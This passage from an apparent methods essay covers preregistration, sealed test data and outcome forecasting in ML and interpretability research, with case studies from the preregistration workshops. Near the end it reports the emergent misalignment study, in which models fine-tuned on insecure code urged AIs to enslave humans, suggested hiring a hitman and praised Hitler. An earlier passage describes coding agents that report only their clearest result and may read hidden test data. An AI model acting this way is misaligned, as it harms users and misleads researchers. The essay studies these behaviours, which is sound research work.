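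The pipeline suits claims about a population of networks, such as "networks with this property behave this way". It is harder to apply to a claim about one existing model, such as GPT-2, where researchers usually have to settle for testing on new inputs.

### Fixing an intervention on a model that already exists

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) used new inputs in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. They studied sign errors, in which a model does a long calculation correctly except for one plus or minus. For example, Qwen-2.5-72B gave the determinant of a matrix as 323 instead of 83 because it wrote a minus where it needed a plus. The researchers wanted to know which layers write the sign and whether an edit there could correct it.

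One team used a discovery batch of 1,000 solutions to choose the layers, a direction in the activations that seemed to carry the sign, and the pass marks. It committed these choices to a code repository before testing them on 2,253 new solutions from five models and two kinds of problem. Of the 29 registered checks, 23 passed, and the team reported all six failures.

In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting the sign direction corrected 13 of 14 new calculus errors in which the model had wrongly written a minus. With only 14 cases, the true rate could be as low as about two thirds. Subtracting random directions had no such effect. In Phi-4, the team had located the sign-writing layers just as well, but the same edit corrected almost nothing. They attribute this to Phi-4 writing the sign redundantly across about 15 layers. If the team had been free to change the procedure after seeing the results, they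 could have adjusted the edit until it worked on Phi-4, or dropped Phi-4 as an odd case. They would have missed the paper's main finding, that knowing where a model makes a decision does not guarantee being able to change it there.

Fixing the method in advance can also make it clear when the researcher's favourite loses. *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner's research note from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares ways of grouping small pieces of a network into mechanisms while keeping everything else the same. Mayner registered one measure of similarity as the primary method and predicted that it would beat a measure based on which pieces matter at the same time, but it lost. Without the registration, it would have been easy to present the winner as the method under study all along.

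A plan can also include conditions for dropping part of a study. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, edited language models' activations to correct the models' decisions about whether to use a tool, ask for clarification, answer directly or decline. They had planned to use three benchmarks. On one, agreement between the measured decisions across paraphrases was only 0.56, below the required 0.80, and there were too few errors of the right kinds. They dropped that benchmark, as the plan specified, before trying any edits on it.

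For three models, Li and Li also set in advance ten conditions that an edit had to meet before they would call it a repair. In two of the models, the edits gave promising results but did not qualify. Of the decisions that moved away from the targeted error, 58% in one model and 63% in the other changed to the right action, but the samples were too small to rule out a much lower rate.

Li and Li's plan, however, shows that a preregistered measure can be too lenient. They measured harm as the number of correct decisions the edit spoiled divided by all originally correct decisions, including the many that the edit never touched. In Phi-3.5, which was not among the three models in the sealed evaluations, an edit with a large net benefit spoiled 52 of the 93 correct decisions it touched. Li and Li kept the registered measure for their verdicts, reported the stricter one beside it, and said that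 no model they evaluated met the stricter standard. That seems the best way to handle a registered measure that turns out to be too lenient.

The amount of data should also be fixed in advance. A researcher who checks the result after every batch of prompts and stops when it looks good will tend to stop when it looks good by chance. The simplest remedy is to state the number of prompts in the plan. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a more flexible remedy, a kind of confidence interval that stays valid however often the researcher checks the result and whenever they stop. Asiaee applied it to circuits for the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 and found that the data did not support some apparent differences between methods.

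### Proving the date

A plan on the researcher's own laptop proves nothing to anyone else about when it was written. There are three common ways to date one:

- *A registry.* The Open Science Framework or AsPredicted stamps the plan with its own clock. This is the easiest kind of date for a stranger to check.
- *A repository commit.* Hofman and colleagues suggest saving the forms for phases A and B alongside the project's code, which takes seconds. But the date on a Git commit comes from the researcher's computer, where anyone can change it, and researchers can rewrite a repository's history. The commit is better evidence if they push it to a public host before the run, so that the host and other people have their own records of it.
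- *A hash.* A program such as SHA-256 turns a file into a string of 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string. A researcher can publish the string now and the plan later, and readers can check that the two match. The string itself has no date, so the researcher has to post it somewhere that someone else dates.

Another weakness of hashes and private registrations is that a researcher could timestamp ten contradictory plans and later reveal only the one that matched the results. Listing every plan for a project in one public place makes this much harder.

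*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how evaluation rules affect model rankings, combines several of these methods. Its researchers froze their plan at 14:59 on 3 October 2026, recorded its hash, and kept a timestamped ledger of every later change. They stated that they had done three of the 13 training runs planned for one comparison before the freeze and ten after it, so a sceptical reader can disregard the first three.

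### Runs made before the date

Even a perfect time stamp does not show how many experiments researchers ran before writing the plan, and with language models that number can be large.

In the earlier example, a correct explanation passes a test 80% of the time and a false one 10%. Suppose a researcher tries fifteen prompt variants in a pilot and registers one that passed. If the variants are independent, at least one passes 79% of the time when the explanation is false (1 − 0.9^15) and almost always when it is true. Finding a passing variant in the pilot therefore multiplies the odds that the explanation is true by only about 1.3.

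The registered test may add no further evidence. If the researcher reruns the winning variant on the same inputs, with randomness in the model's output switched off, the model will give practically the same answers. The test can't fail, but a reader who doesn't know about the pilot will still multiply the odds that the explanation is true by 8. If the researcher instead uses new inputs, and a false explanation again has only a 10% chance of passing, the factor of 8 is justified whether the pilot tried fifteen variants or fifty.

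If new sentences from the same template share the quirk that made the chosen variant work, a false explanation's chance of passing is well above 10%. Readers need the pilot history to judge this risk, and they may assume it is low if the registration omits that history.

AI coding agents make it harder for researchers to know what has already been tried. A researcher might ask an agent to find the circuit for a task, and the agent might try thirty combinations of ablation and threshold overnight and report only the clearest result. The researcher, having seen one result, could honestly write "no pilot work". To prevent this, the team can have software log every run automatically and then copy the total into the plan. P6, one of the six students, similarly suggested that software should record and time-stamp each step of data preparation and training. The team can also include the agent's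 instructions in the plan and keep the test inputs where the agent can't read them. Otherwise the agent may use them while debugging, without anyone having decided to allow it.

### A filled-in form for a circuit study

The study below is invented. Its researchers have noticed that GPT-2 small continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. They suspect that a few attention heads carry the information that "keys" is plural. Their preregistration form has two phases, like Hofman and colleagues' form. It also includes a pilot history, like Vaccaro's, and a sealed batch, like Agarwal and colleagues'.

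**Phase A, registered before the main search**

| Entry | Answer |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most ten of the model's 144 attention heads carry the first noun's number (singular or plural) to the verb. |
| Rival | The work is spread widely, so switching off random heads from the same layers does about as much damage. |
| Already seen | We tried 40 sentences by hand. An AI agent ran 31 trial searches with three kinds of ablation. Averages gave the clearest result, which is partly why we chose them. We also tried GPT-2 medium, where the effect was weaker. |
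| Model | GPT-2 small. The hash of the weights file is attached. |
| Sentences | 60 pairs of nouns not used in the pilot, with ten sentences each. Half the sentences have a singular first noun. We will search with 40 pairs. A colleague has sealed the other 20 pairs (200 sentences), plus 100 sentences of another form, such as "The keys that the guard lost". |
| Measure | The model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. We average over sentences before calculating percentages. |
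| Ablation | Replace a head's output at the last word before the verb with its average over the search sentences. |
| Search rule | Ablate each head alone. Keep those that cut the measure by at least 3%, up to the ten largest. If there are none, stop and report that. |
| Controls | 59 random sets of heads, equal in number to the circuit and from the same layers, and 100 "John and Mary" sentences. |

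**Phase B, registered after the search and before anyone opens the sealed sentences**

| Entry | Answer |
|---|---|
| Circuit | Eight heads, listed in the attached file. |
| Prediction 1 | Ablating all eight cuts the measure by at least 50% on the 200 sealed sentences. Credence: 75%. |
| Prediction 2 | It cuts the measure by more than any of the 59 random sets does. Credence: 85%. |
| Prediction 3 | It cuts the preference for "Mary" over "John" by less than 15%. Credence: 55%. |
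| Prediction 4 | Prediction 1 also holds for the 100 sentences of the other form. Credence: 40%. |
| What we will write | If 1, 2 and 3 hold, the abstract will say that these heads carry number. If only 3 fails, it will say that they matter for agreement but also for an unrelated task. If 1 or 2 fails, it will say that we did not confirm the circuit. Prediction 4 decides only whether we extend the claim to other sentence forms. |
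| Exclusions | Sentences on which the unedited model prefers the wrong verb. If there are more than 40 among the 200, the test is void. |
| Amount of data | All the sealed sentences, in one run, with no look at partial results. |
| Secondary analysis | Repeat everything with zeros instead of averages, and report it whatever it shows. |
| Changes since phase A | We dropped 12 search sentences because GPT-2 splits one of their nouns into two pieces. The same rule will apply to the sealed sentences. |
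| Access to sealed data | None, by us or by the agent. The file is on our colleague's computer. |
| Date | Both phases are on the Open Science Framework. We pushed the code to a public repository before registering phase B. |

The second prediction uses 59 random sets, the same as the number of random directions that Li and Li used. Using more sets makes the prediction stronger. If the circuit were no better than a random set, it would have a 1 in 60 chance, or about 1.7%, of beating all 59. With only nine sets, the chance would be 1 in 10.

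The researchers give the third prediction only 55% because Li and Subramani found that switching off one task's circuit often harms other tasks almost as much. They include the analysis with zeros because the 2023 circuit's score depended heavily on the kind of ablation. They also disclose, in their note on the 31 trial searches, that averages had already done best in a small comparison, though it used none of the sealed nouns.

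## Having the plan reviewed before the experiment is run

The form for the "keys to the cabinet" study settles nearly every choice in advance, but only the researchers have checked whether the choices are good. An outside reviewer might notice that the researchers plan to overwrite each attention head only at the last word before the verb, so they could miss a head that passes on the plural at an earlier word. The team can change the plan if the reviewer points this out before the search, but afterwards it can only list the gap as a limitation.

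In a registered report, this early review also decides whether the paper will be published. Reviewers judge the paper's question, theory and methods, as Chambers and Tzavella (2021) explain in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*. Søgaard and colleagues point out that some people use "preregistration" only for plans that have been through such a review, so readers may want to check whether a "preregistered" paper's plan was reviewed.

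Machine-learning researchers tried reviewing plans before results at three workshops between 2019 and 2021.

### From seven papers to twenty-three to three

The first workshop was part of the 2019 International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV). In their call for papers, *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?* (2019), Henriques, Albanie and colleagues complained about the influence of benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare methods. Reviewers can be tempted to favour small gains on a benchmark over other scientific merits. Authors then add unrelated improvements to beat the best published score, which makes it hard to tell whether their main idea helped. Reviewers who see a plan without results have no score to compare, so they have to ask whether the experiment could disprove the hypothesis.

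Teams had to submit their plans by 20 July 2019 and had eleven weeks, from 10 August to 26 October, to run the experiments. VisionBib's *Journals starting with prer*, part of an index of computer vision papers, lists seven papers from the workshop. Five of them are in the open-access proceedings, CVF's *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019).

In December 2020 the workshop moved to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), who organised it as *The pre-registration experiment*, also complained that researchers usually leave out their negative results, so other groups waste time rediscovering them. The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), contain 23 results papers. One of the eight contributed talks, about agents that work against each other, has no paper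 in the volume, so reviewers must have accepted at least 24 proposals.

The 2021 workshop accepted ten proposals, but only three led to papers in its proceedings (listed in dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021*, 2021).

| Workshop | Papers or proposals accepted | Papers in the proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| ICCV 2019 | 7 listed | 5 |
| NeurIPS 2020 | at least 24 | 23 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 10 | 3 |

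### How the 2021 workshop reviewed a paper twice

1. *Proposal.* By 19 September 2021, authors submitted up to five pages, not counting references. They described the idea and the experiments in detail but could not include experimental results.
2. *Review.* Reviewers had about a week. They judged the argument for the idea and whether the planned experiments could adequately support or refute it.
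3. *Rebuttal.* Authors could answer the reviews from 1 to 8 October, and the organisers announced their decisions on 22 October.
4. *Presentation.* On 13 December, authors presented their proposals online, with posters and three-minute videos.
5. *Experiments.* Authors could start once the organisers had accepted the proposal, and had until 7 May 2022 to submit results, about six and a half months.
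6. *Second review.* The authors submitted one paper containing both the proposal and the results, with a recommended limit of four extra pages for the experiments. Reviewers checked that the authors had made a good-faith attempt to carry out the plan.

A failed hypothesis was not grounds for rejecting a paper at the last step. The proposals were "non-archival", meaning they did not count as formal publications, but the finished papers appeared in a volume of the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* (PMLR).

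The ban on results in proposals can keep useful information from reviewers, such as whether the method ran at all in a small-scale trial. Some proposals worked around the ban by mentioning preliminary experiments without giving figures. It would probably have been better to allow a short pilot history, as Vaccaro's template does.

### A brain model that did not resist attack

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Simulated Cerebellum* (2020), Liu, Li and Chen studied adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to fool a network. For instance, an attacker might alter a few shades of grey in a picture of a handwritten 3 so that the network reads it as an 8. The team simulated the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in learning movements, and predicted that three of its characteristics would help it resist such attacks:

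- It has one very wide layer of cells instead of many narrower layers.
- Some of its connections weaken after prolonged activity, which the team modelled by subtracting a running average.
- Its wiring is sparse, with each cell in the wide layer receiving only about four inputs.

They chose a question for which either answer would be interesting. Engineers could copy the characteristics if they helped, and neuroscientists could try to fool real brains in the same way if they didn't.

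The table gives the share of handwritten digits that each network still read correctly. The weaker attack could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the range from black to white, and the stronger one by up to three tenths.

| Network | No attack | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep network | 99.2% | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| Plain one-layer model | 96.5% | 14.8% | 1.2% |
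| With weakening connections | 96.7% | 14.5% | 1.2% |
| With sparse wiring | 96.0% | 17.6% | 0.5% |
| With both (the "cerebellum") | 96.1% | 55.8% | 4.9% |

Liu and colleagues concluded that the three mechanisms brought no significant improvement. A team that wanted a positive result could have used the same table to claim that cerebellar wiring nearly quadruples accuracy under attack (from 14.8% to 55.8%) and beats a deep network. The proposal did not rule out that claim, because it set no threshold for an improvement.

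The team's reading is probably better. The stronger attack still succeeded against the cerebellum model about 95% of the time, and the big jump did not recur with colour photographs. On those, a standard image network with a plain wide layer added scored 43.8% under the weaker attack. Adding both other characteristics raised the score to only 45.4%, less than either achieved alone. Still, a reviewer could have settled this at the proposal stage by asking how many percentage points of improvement would count.

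The team listed its changes to the plan in a section headed "Documented Modifications". They trained and attacked with batches of 50 images instead of 10 to save time, and tested layers of up to 200,000 cells instead of 50,000. They also skipped a planned check for *gradient masking*, in which a network seems robust only because the attack can't find its weak points. They reasoned that there was no considerable robustness to explain, but the check would have helped readers interpret the 55.8%.

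According to that section, the team made no other changes, but the results differ from the proposal in at least two other ways. The attack's step size is 0.01 in the proposed settings and 0.1 in the final ones. The proposal had allowed for tuning the attack, so this hardly breaks the plan, but the section should have listed it. The team had also planned to test whether attacks designed for one trained copy of the model fool another, and the results don't include this test. Neither omission looks like an attempt to hide anything, but they suggest that the second review was not a line-by-line check.

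The plan did help with one unexpected result. When the team trained and attacked a cerebellum-like model one image at a time, its accuracy was 95.2% under the weaker attack and 48.0% under the stronger one. This could have been a paper's headline result, but Liu and colleagues put it in an appendix because it was outside the protocol. They suspected that they had not tuned the attack properly for single images, but could not check because these runs took 50 times as long.

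### A hypothesis that the experiment never reached

Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, also reported a negative result, but it is weaker evidence against the hypothesis they tested. They worked with networks that keep changing their connections while they act, following rules based on which units are active together. In earlier work, two of the three had given every connection its own rule. An animal's genome is far too small to specify every connection in its brain, so the team predicted that making many connections share a few rules would help a network adapt to new situations.

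The researchers planned to try seven degrees of sharing on a simulated racing car and a simulated four-legged robot. Each task had five variations, such as a damaged leg or a slippery road, and the networks would train on four and be tested on the fifth.

The networks with shared rules did not learn to walk. With a separate rule for every connection, the robot covered an average distance of 928 on the standard body. With shared rules, the averages ranged from −1 to 3. On the car task, networks with shared rules scored 6 at the only degree of sharing tested, compared with 674 for networks with separate rules.

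The prediction was about how well networks adapt to a body they haven't trained on. A network that can't walk on any body provides almost no evidence about this. Palm and colleagues write that their results do not support the hypothesis. This is accurate, but the results are also weak evidence against it. They also cite parallel work in which Pedersen and Risi started with separate rules, repeatedly merged similar ones, and found that the networks adapted better. The plan needed a condition such as "if the shared-rule networks don't reach half the score of the others in training, we have not tested the hypothesis". A reviewer might have prompted the team to add one by asking what they would conclude if the networks didn't learn.

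The team reports its changes to the plan clearly. Two of the seven degrees of sharing needed too much memory. After the first failure, the team ran the remaining ones only on the standard body. A section labelled post-hoc describes attempts to improve the result, including a lower learning rate, fewer rules, and a different training algorithm that raised the score to 555. The team concludes that it is hard to learn the rules and which connection uses each rule at the same time.

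### A plan that shrank

Chandra, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *On Initial Pools for Deep Active Learning*, studied how to reduce the cost of labelling images. In active learning, a model trains on a small labelled pool, picks the images it would learn most from, gets labels for them, and repeats. Researchers normally choose the first pool at random. The team predicted that a carefully chosen first pool would reduce errors throughout, and most at the start.

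Their list of changes is long:

- They replaced two proposed ways of finding difficult images with a newer and stronger one, and one clustering method with another.
- They repeated each experiment three times instead of five.
- They reported seven of ten planned methods for picking later images.
- They dropped a set of extra experiments that would have mixed easy and difficult images.
- They left one method out on one dataset because a single run took over 100 hours on their graphics card.
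- They added a control in which the model picked all later images at random.

The control is an improvement because if a cleverly chosen first pool helped just as much when later images were random, the benefit would not come from active learning. The team made the cuts because it lacked time and computing power, and it could have foreseen some of them by timing one run of the slowest method before submitting the plan. Since a team may still run short, a plan can also list which experiments to drop first, so that the results don't influence the choice.

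Most of the deliberately chosen pools did no better in the end than random ones. One kind of pool contained the images that a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, found hardest to rebuild. Models that started with these pools did badly at first on all four datasets. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, they started about 11 percentage points behind the others, yet they finished ahead in six of the seven set-ups.

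This is the reverse of the predicted pattern, in which an early advantage fades. Without the proposal, a reader might well take the CIFAR-100 result as a partial success for the hypothesis. Chandra and colleagues called their results inconclusive and the VAE result an interesting trend. They followed up on that trend with two smaller experiments, each repeated only twice, and found marginal gains.

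### Negative results that others could use

*Elevating Perceptual Sample Quality in Probabilistic Circuits through Differentiable Sampling* (Lang, Mundt and colleagues, 2022), in the 2021 volume, is about probabilistic circuits, which can calculate many probabilities exactly but produce poorer images than neural networks do. The team predicted that training the circuits on how their images look would close the gap. The abstract states this hypothesis, then reports that the experiments reject it "for now". It adds that the new images were about as good as those from ordinary circuits and could have richer contrast and colour. Readers can therefore distinguish the claim the team set out to test from what it noticed along the way.

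A second paper from 2021, *On Challenges in Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (Narayanan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2022), studied how to get models to group images from an unfamiliar source, such as sketches after training on photographs, without any labels. A simple baseline outperformed sophisticated methods designed for such problems. The published abstract of the third, *Benchmarking Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Thodoroff, Li and Lawrence, 2022), still contains the words "This proposal aims to study" and gives no outcome.

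In another negative result from the 2020 volume, Lockwood and Si tried to teach part-quantum, part-classical models to play two Atari games. According to *A Survey on Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2022), none of the twelve designs they tried learned at all. Lockwood and Si blamed the models' size, about 10,000 parameters compared with a million in the classical network. *A quantum-classical reinforcement learning model to play Atari games* (2024) reports that another team's hybrid model solved Pong and played Breakout about as well as a classical one. That team found that rescaling the rewards and adjusting one learning rate made a notable difference. The earlier failure was therefore due to particular designs and settings, as Lockwood and Si had allowed, and its publication gave the later team a specific result to overturn.

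At least four of the 23 papers from 2020 thus ended in failure or without a clear answer, and the true number could be much higher. The organisers' opening talk at the 2021 workshop included a summary of positive and negative results from earlier years, according to NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021), but the written description gives no figures.

### The interpretability proposal that did not return

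One of the ten proposals from 2021, by Sebastian Palacio and colleagues, was about interpretability. It introduced IteROAR, a way to evaluate *feature-importance methods*. These methods score each part of an input, such as each pixel, by how much it contributed to a network's decision. They produce appealing heat maps, and it is easy to accept a map that highlights the dog in a picture of a dog.

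The name refers to ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", a test from *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018). A researcher deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest in every image, trains a new network on the damaged images, and measures how far accuracy falls. If the method has found the important pixels, accuracy should fall a lot. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), a critique of the test, explains that retraining seemed necessary because earlier tests damaged only the test images, so nobody could tell whether a network failed because it had lost important information or because it had not been trained on damaged images.

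Seven accepted proposals, including IteROAR, have no results paper in the workshop's proceedings. The researchers may have published elsewhere, run the experiments and lost interest, or never run them, and the proceedings don't show which. Medical trial registries handle this better because a registered trial without results stays listed as unfinished. A workshop could likewise list every accepted proposal with its outcome, and give the reason if the experiment was not run.

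### Why the workshops stopped

NeurIPS did not host the workshop again after 2021. The best-documented problem is the drop in finished papers, from 23 to three. By May 2022 the organisers could see how few authors had submitted results, early enough to decide against another December workshop. This may be why the workshop did not return to NeurIPS, but that is a guess.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the number of accepted proposals had already fallen from at least 24 to ten before any of the 2021 authors failed to return. Reviewers may have become stricter, or fewer people may have applied. There was still some demand. In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues mentioned several requests to repeat the event. Four of the ten proposals in 2021 also had an author with a paper in the 2020 volume, but only one of those four led to a results paper.

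The timing of the rewards may have contributed. A 2021 author could present a poster in December, discuss the idea with colleagues and list the workshop on a CV before running any experiments. The author then faced several months of work for a paper that might report a failure. In an ordinary registered report, the author has no publication until the experiment is finished. This explanation fits the numbers, but nobody appears to have asked the seven missing teams whether it is right.

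Computing costs led Chandra and colleagues to run fewer repetitions, ruled out two of Palm and colleagues' settings, and kept Liu and colleagues from checking their most surprising result. All three teams still finished their papers, but cost could have stopped other teams completely. A fixed plan makes this more likely, because researchers without one can quietly switch to a cheaper experiment.

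Machine learning researchers usually gain more from a main conference paper than from a workshop paper, so an author with a good result had a reason to take it elsewhere. There is little evidence about how much credit the workshop's papers earned. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) builds on a method that Monteiro and colleagues published in the 2020 volume, which shows that the work was useful to others but not that it helped anyone get a job. The proposals themselves earned no formal credit. In medicine, by contrast, van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that some journals publish study plans as citable papers.

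Machine learning moves quickly, and the more than seven months between the proposal and results deadlines in 2021 were long enough for a rival to publish first. Narayanan and colleagues presented "unsupervised domain generalization" as a new problem, and *Towards Unsupervised Domain Generalization*, by another team, did the same with a somewhat different definition. Narayanan's team still finished its paper, and its dated proposal could help show that it had the idea independently. Chandra and colleagues' switch to newer methods is weak evidence of the field's speed, because their proposal already cited one of the replacements. No one has shown that any team gave up because another published first.

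The format may also suit too little of the field's research, because an interpretability researcher who is still looking for a hypothesis has nothing to submit by a September deadline. P4, one of the six PhD students who tried Hofman and colleagues' forms, was enthusiastic about preregistration but seemed concerned that the forms would not have worked for one of P4's earlier analyses, which had led to important insights into transformers, the type of network behind language models. This is one student's view of a different procedure, but it is consistent with the kinds of study the workshops attracted, many of which proposed a method and a test of whether it would beat existing ones.

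### Getting a plan reviewed without a workshop

A journal or conference can offer registered reports even if it doesn't require preregistration. Anyone who wants to submit one should ask the editors before running the experiment.

A supervisor can do much the same for a student. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest building preregistration into the research proposals that students write for applied courses. The supervisor could approve or grade the plan before the student runs the experiment. If the grade depends on the plan and how carefully the student carries it out, the student has less reason to want a positive result.

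Two research groups could also review each other's plans. The reviewer should be someone who doubts the hypothesis and knows the method. A week was enough for the 2021 workshop. For the "keys to the cabinet" study, the team could send its phase A form to a group that studies circuits and ask, in particular, "If we get the results we predict, what will you still not believe?" If the reviewer answers that the heads might track the first noun rather than the subject, the team can add sentences in which the first noun is not the subject before the colleague seals the test set.

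## Asking other people and language models to forecast the result

The people who review the plan for the "keys to the cabinet" study could also record their own forecasts of the result. The team gave a 75% probability to its main prediction, that switching off eight attention heads would at least halve GPT-2's preference for the right verb. If ten circuit researchers who have read only the plan give that prediction 80% on average, a success would mostly confirm what the field already expected, but if they give it 15%, the same success should change a lot of minds. Without these forecasts, nobody can tell whether the team is right to call the result surprising or a reader is right to call it obvious.

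The method comes from social science. The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed in *Predict Science to Improve Science* (2019) that researchers routinely collect forecasts of a study's results in advance. Forecasts show how far a result departs from what experts believed. They also make null results more interesting, because finding that a programme had no effect is surprising if most experts expected a large one. And they can help a researcher who has ten ideas but only enough money to test three choose among them. In 2020 the economists opened the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post surveys to collect forecasts.

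DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academics to forecast how hard people would work at a dull button-pressing task under 15 conditions, such as various kinds of payment. The average forecast was more accurate than nearly every individual forecast, and the more eminent academics did no better than the rest. Non-experts were worse at predicting the size of the effects, but about as good at ranking them. Researchers surveying colleagues about a neural network should probably ask many people and publish the average, without worrying much about how eminent the forecasters are.

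### Designing the survey

People asked to forecast a result should know the method but not the outcome. A team's friends are the easiest to reach but may share its assumptions, so it helps to include people who don't. The team should report how many people it asked and how many answered, since people with strong opinions may be more likely to reply.

A question that mentions only the true result can give it away. Suppose the team has already found that switching off the eight heads makes GPT-2 prefer the wrong verb. Asking "How likely is it that this reverses the model's preference?" makes the answer easy to guess, because few people would ask about something so odd unless it had happened. When the outcome is a number, the team can instead divide the whole range into four options: the preference reverses, falls by at least half without reversing, falls by less than half, or doesn't fall.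 Respondents then spread 100% over them.

Open-ended findings are harder because somebody has to invent plausible false results to mix with the true ones. A colleague who hasn't seen the results should again do this, since someone who has seen them may write false ones that are duller or vaguer than the true ones. The team can also ask a few people who know nothing about the field to guess which items on the list are real. If they do much better than chance, the wording probably reveals the answers.

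The best time to ask for forecasts is before the experiment, when nobody can leak the result or choose questions to suit it. But many findings are accidental, so the team couldn't have asked about them in advance. A survey taken after the team has the results but before it releases them, like the questionnaire about the maze-solving mouse, still protects respondents from hindsight, though the team may choose to ask only about its most striking findings. After release, respondents may already have heard the answer.

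### Bad code and bad advice

The best-known survey of this kind in AI safety was about an accidental finding. Jan Betley and colleagues were studying whether language models can describe their own behaviour, and had trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. When they asked the model how aligned it was with human values, it gave itself a low score. Betley wondered whether the score was accurate and started asking the model questions unrelated to code.

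When asked for thoughts about AI, the model sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans. When a user complained about a husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. The team used the term *emergent misalignment* to mean that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly across unrelated subjects. They announced the finding in February 2025, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account.

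The training data contained 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. Afterwards the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a class. The team reported that a "jailbroken" model, trained to comply with harmful requests, behaved differently. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, but gave harmful answers to people who had asked for nothing harmful.

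### What the survey asked

Owain Evans, who leads the nonprofit behind the research, described the survey when announcing the result, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the description in *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Before the release, researchers read a long list of possible experimental results and judged how surprising each would be. The list mixed the team's real findings with other plausible experiments and outcomes. Evans reported that respondents found the real findings highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

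Evans told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2025) that the survey's respondents included AI researchers and safety researchers. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Evans described the survey as "little" and repeated that people had not expected the result. Evans also knew of no theory that had predicted it.

Mixing true and false results was a good choice because it let the team ask about a strange finding without revealing that it was real. But Evans's description omits how many people answered, how they rated each item, and what the false results were. The ratings of the false results matter a lot. If respondents gave the real findings 8 out of 10 for surprise and the invented ones 7.5, they found nearly everything on the list surprising.

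A rating of surprise is also vaguer than a probability, since "highly surprising" might mean 30% to one respondent and 0.1% to another. Respondents seem to have reacted most strongly to the most lurid details. Evans told Filan that the team had picked some of the more colourful answers for the paper's figures, so surprise at praise for Hitler may be weak evidence of how surprising the model's typical answers were.

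Even so, the survey helped the team respond when several people on Twitter said they would have expected the result. One wrote that broad misalignment followed fairly straightforwardly from training a model to undermine its users. Evans answered that researchers who hadn't known the results did not expect them. The critic accepted this but disagreed with those researchers. Another commenter had in fact predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would change others in unpredictable ways. Mowshowitz gave the prediction only a little credit because so many outcomes would fit it.

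*Nature*'s *Peer Review File* contains a similar argument. One referee said the result wasn't surprising, because researchers had shown in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, so narrow training could weaken refusal everywhere. The team replied that its models' main fault was giving malicious answers to innocent questions, rather than failing to refuse. The reply seems right, but a survey asking people who knew the 2024 result to give a probability for the new one could have supplied better evidence than either side's intuition.

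### Surprising, on questions chosen by hand

The team chose the eight questions that produced the 20% figure. It also wrote and preregistered 48 others, on which the rate fell to about 6%. Such a drop is normal when researchers pick questions that show a strong effect and then test new ones.

A commenter named Johnson wrote that the team had not shared how it chose the eight questions, and that all of the dramatic headline figures involved hand selection or similar choices. On the preregistered questions, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 5.7% of the time, nearly the same as the jailbroken model's 5.2%. Johnson accepted that even 5% might be surprising when the training data consist of code, but thought the results showed that misalignment transfers poorly from one domain to another.

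This criticism is compatible with the survey, because respondents were judging how likely a finding was before they saw any evidence, while Johnson was judging the evidence. Suppose the average respondent had given the effect a 5% chance of being real (odds of 1 to 19). If the experiment's outcome is 20 times as likely when the effect is real as when it isn't, a reader who starts from that forecast should end at about 51%. If hand-picked questions weaken the evidence so that the ratio is only 5, the reader should end at about 21%. A low forecast makes a result more important if it holds up, but readers should also demand stronger evidence for it.

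The team told the referees that the preregistered questions were meant to show that the effect was not an artefact of the original eight questions, and that its exact size mattered less than its existence. This is a fair defence of the claim that the effect exists, but a weaker one of the claim that insecure-code models differ from jailbroken ones. That second claim requires comparing rates, and the two rates are nearly equal on the preregistered questions. But the team had other evidence for the difference, including how often the models comply with harmful requests.

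Later work has mostly settled that the effect is real. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Ed Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025), reports misaligned answers 18–39% of the time in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. An earlier Qwen model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, and a third of its answers were incoherent. But Turner and Soligo's team used the same eight questions, for consistency, so the complaint about selection still applies. Johnson also objected that bad medical advice is only a short step from bad relationship advice, but the team thought recommending murder was quite far removed from recommending the wrong vitamin.

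The authors gave better evidence against Johnson in their reply to the referees. They trained GPT-4.1, a newer model, on the insecure code and tested it on the 48 preregistered questions, where it gave misaligned answers much more often than GPT-4o had. Other researchers have since used those questions as the main test in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (2026). They chose the 48 as a less biased sample and put the original eight in an appendix.

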